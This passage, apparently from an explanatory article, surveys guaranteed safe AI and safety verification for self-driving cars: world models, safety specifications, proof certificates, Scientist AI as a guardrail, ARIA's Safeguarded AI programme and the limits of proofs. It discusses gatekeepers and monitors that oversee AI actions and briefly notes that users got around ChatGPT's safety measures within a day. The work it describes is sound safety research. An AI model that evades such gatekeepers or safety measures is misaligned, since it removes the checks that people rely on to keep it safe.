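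This formula would reject some good models. Suppose a model's predictions of stopping distance are normally distributed with a constant standard deviation s. If the average prediction moves by m, D is m²/2s². If the average rightly moves twice as far when δ doubles, D quadruples but the permitted range only doubles. D also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. When friction falls from 0.8 to 0.7, a car's stopping distance from 72 km/h grows by almost 4 metres, but a model that predicted a distance 4 metres shorter would get the same D as one that predicted 4 metres longer. Engineers would need to add the direction of the response to the specification.

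Ullrich and colleagues also consider what a car should do when its perception fails. Existing monitors can detect that an input is unlike the training data. The software may then switch to a backup, but this doesn't help if the backup relies on the same blinded sensors. The car could make an emergency stop as if there were obstacles everywhere, but that could surprise the drivers behind it.

Their alternative relies on hazards chosen by experts. The car keeps a record of the last few moments before the failure. It uses this record and a store of expert knowledge to generate dangerous ways the scene could develop. On a motorway, these might include a car merging from the side but not oncoming traffic. The system compares each scenario with the training and test data to estimate its probability, then ranks the scenarios by probability multiplied by the severity of the outcome. The trajectory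 planner receives the riskiest scenarios in place of the missing sensor data and plans a stop that would be safe in them.

This would probably produce more sensible stops than assuming obstacles everywhere, but the plan still depends on the quality of the list. Wrong-way drivers exist, for example, but a hazard that never occurred in the test data would get a probability close to zero. A further check doesn't depend on the list. The car compares its earlier predictions of other road users with what they did, and drives more cautiously when the two differ, whether the prediction was poor or the other driver broke the rules. Ullrich and colleagues leave building and evaluating all of these concepts to future work.

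### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want strong evidence of safety before a system acts. They argue that testing can't provide it for powerful AI, because testers can miss failures that users or attackers later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. They compare AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped to bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

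The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that according to the world model the system meets the specification. The certificate can be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on its probability. The world model has to include every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of caution.

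Caution limits performance, as the braking example shows. Suppose the specification requires the car to always be able to stop within 40 metres. To cover ice and hills, the world model allows for any friction from 0.1 upwards and any slope up to 5 per cent. The proof then holds only up to about 22 km/h, so the car is limited to that speed even on a dry, level road. To go faster, the car has to measure friction and slope, and the world model has to include the possible error in those measurements.

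Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of ways to obtain a world model. In the least demanding, developers have no explicit model or use a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. More demanding options include machine-learned causal models that experts have audited. The most demanding include models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a mixture, in which an agent learns a predictive model and builds a symbolic abstraction for use in proofs. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such abstractions.

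In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and other researchers proposed a related system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. For example, it might give a 90 per cent probability to the theory that a road is merely wet, in which case a manoeuvre has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash. It might give the other 10 per cent to black ice, in which case the chance is 50 per cent. The overall probability of a crash is then about 5 per cent, and the guardrail would block the manoeuvre even though it looks safe under the more likely theory. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

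Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest public test of guaranteed safe AI. It began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to prove AI systems safe in real applications, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

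The programme has since changed course. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a planned round of machine-learning research because he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, reports that it has also dropped the second phase of work on physical systems, though the first-phase projects will be completed. The programme now focuses on software tools for writing and checking proofs, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann is the new director.

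In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Power grids and other physical systems remain possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027. Starting with software makes technical sense because people define exactly what each instruction in a program does, while nobody has an equally exact description of a road. For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence that the approach works for cars.

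### When the proof is about the wrong model

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies to the world model, which may differ from the world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody has models of the physical world accurate and complete enough to support strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) adds that a system whose model predicts well can still be unsafe, because errors can also occur when it observes its surroundings, evaluates a plan or carries it out.

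Verified software already has this problem. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about other software, mistakes in the specifications and faults in the verification tools, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered. This supports the objection, but it also suggests that the proofs worked where they applied and narrowed where people had to look for errors.

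Ammann makes a similar argument in reply. As AI takes over finding proofs, people's trust increasingly depends on the specification and the assumptions, so they can concentrate on auditing those. The programme calls for tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and for monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. Proponents can add that testing also relies on assumptions, which are harder to examine because nobody has to write them down.

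This works well for assumptions that people have written down, but less well for things they forgot. A monitor can catch some omissions if they show up before they do harm. In the braking example, gentle braking at the top of the hill would reveal the slope, because the car would slow down less than the model predicts. It would not reveal ice, because gentle braking requires little friction, so the observations would fit the model until the car had to brake hard.
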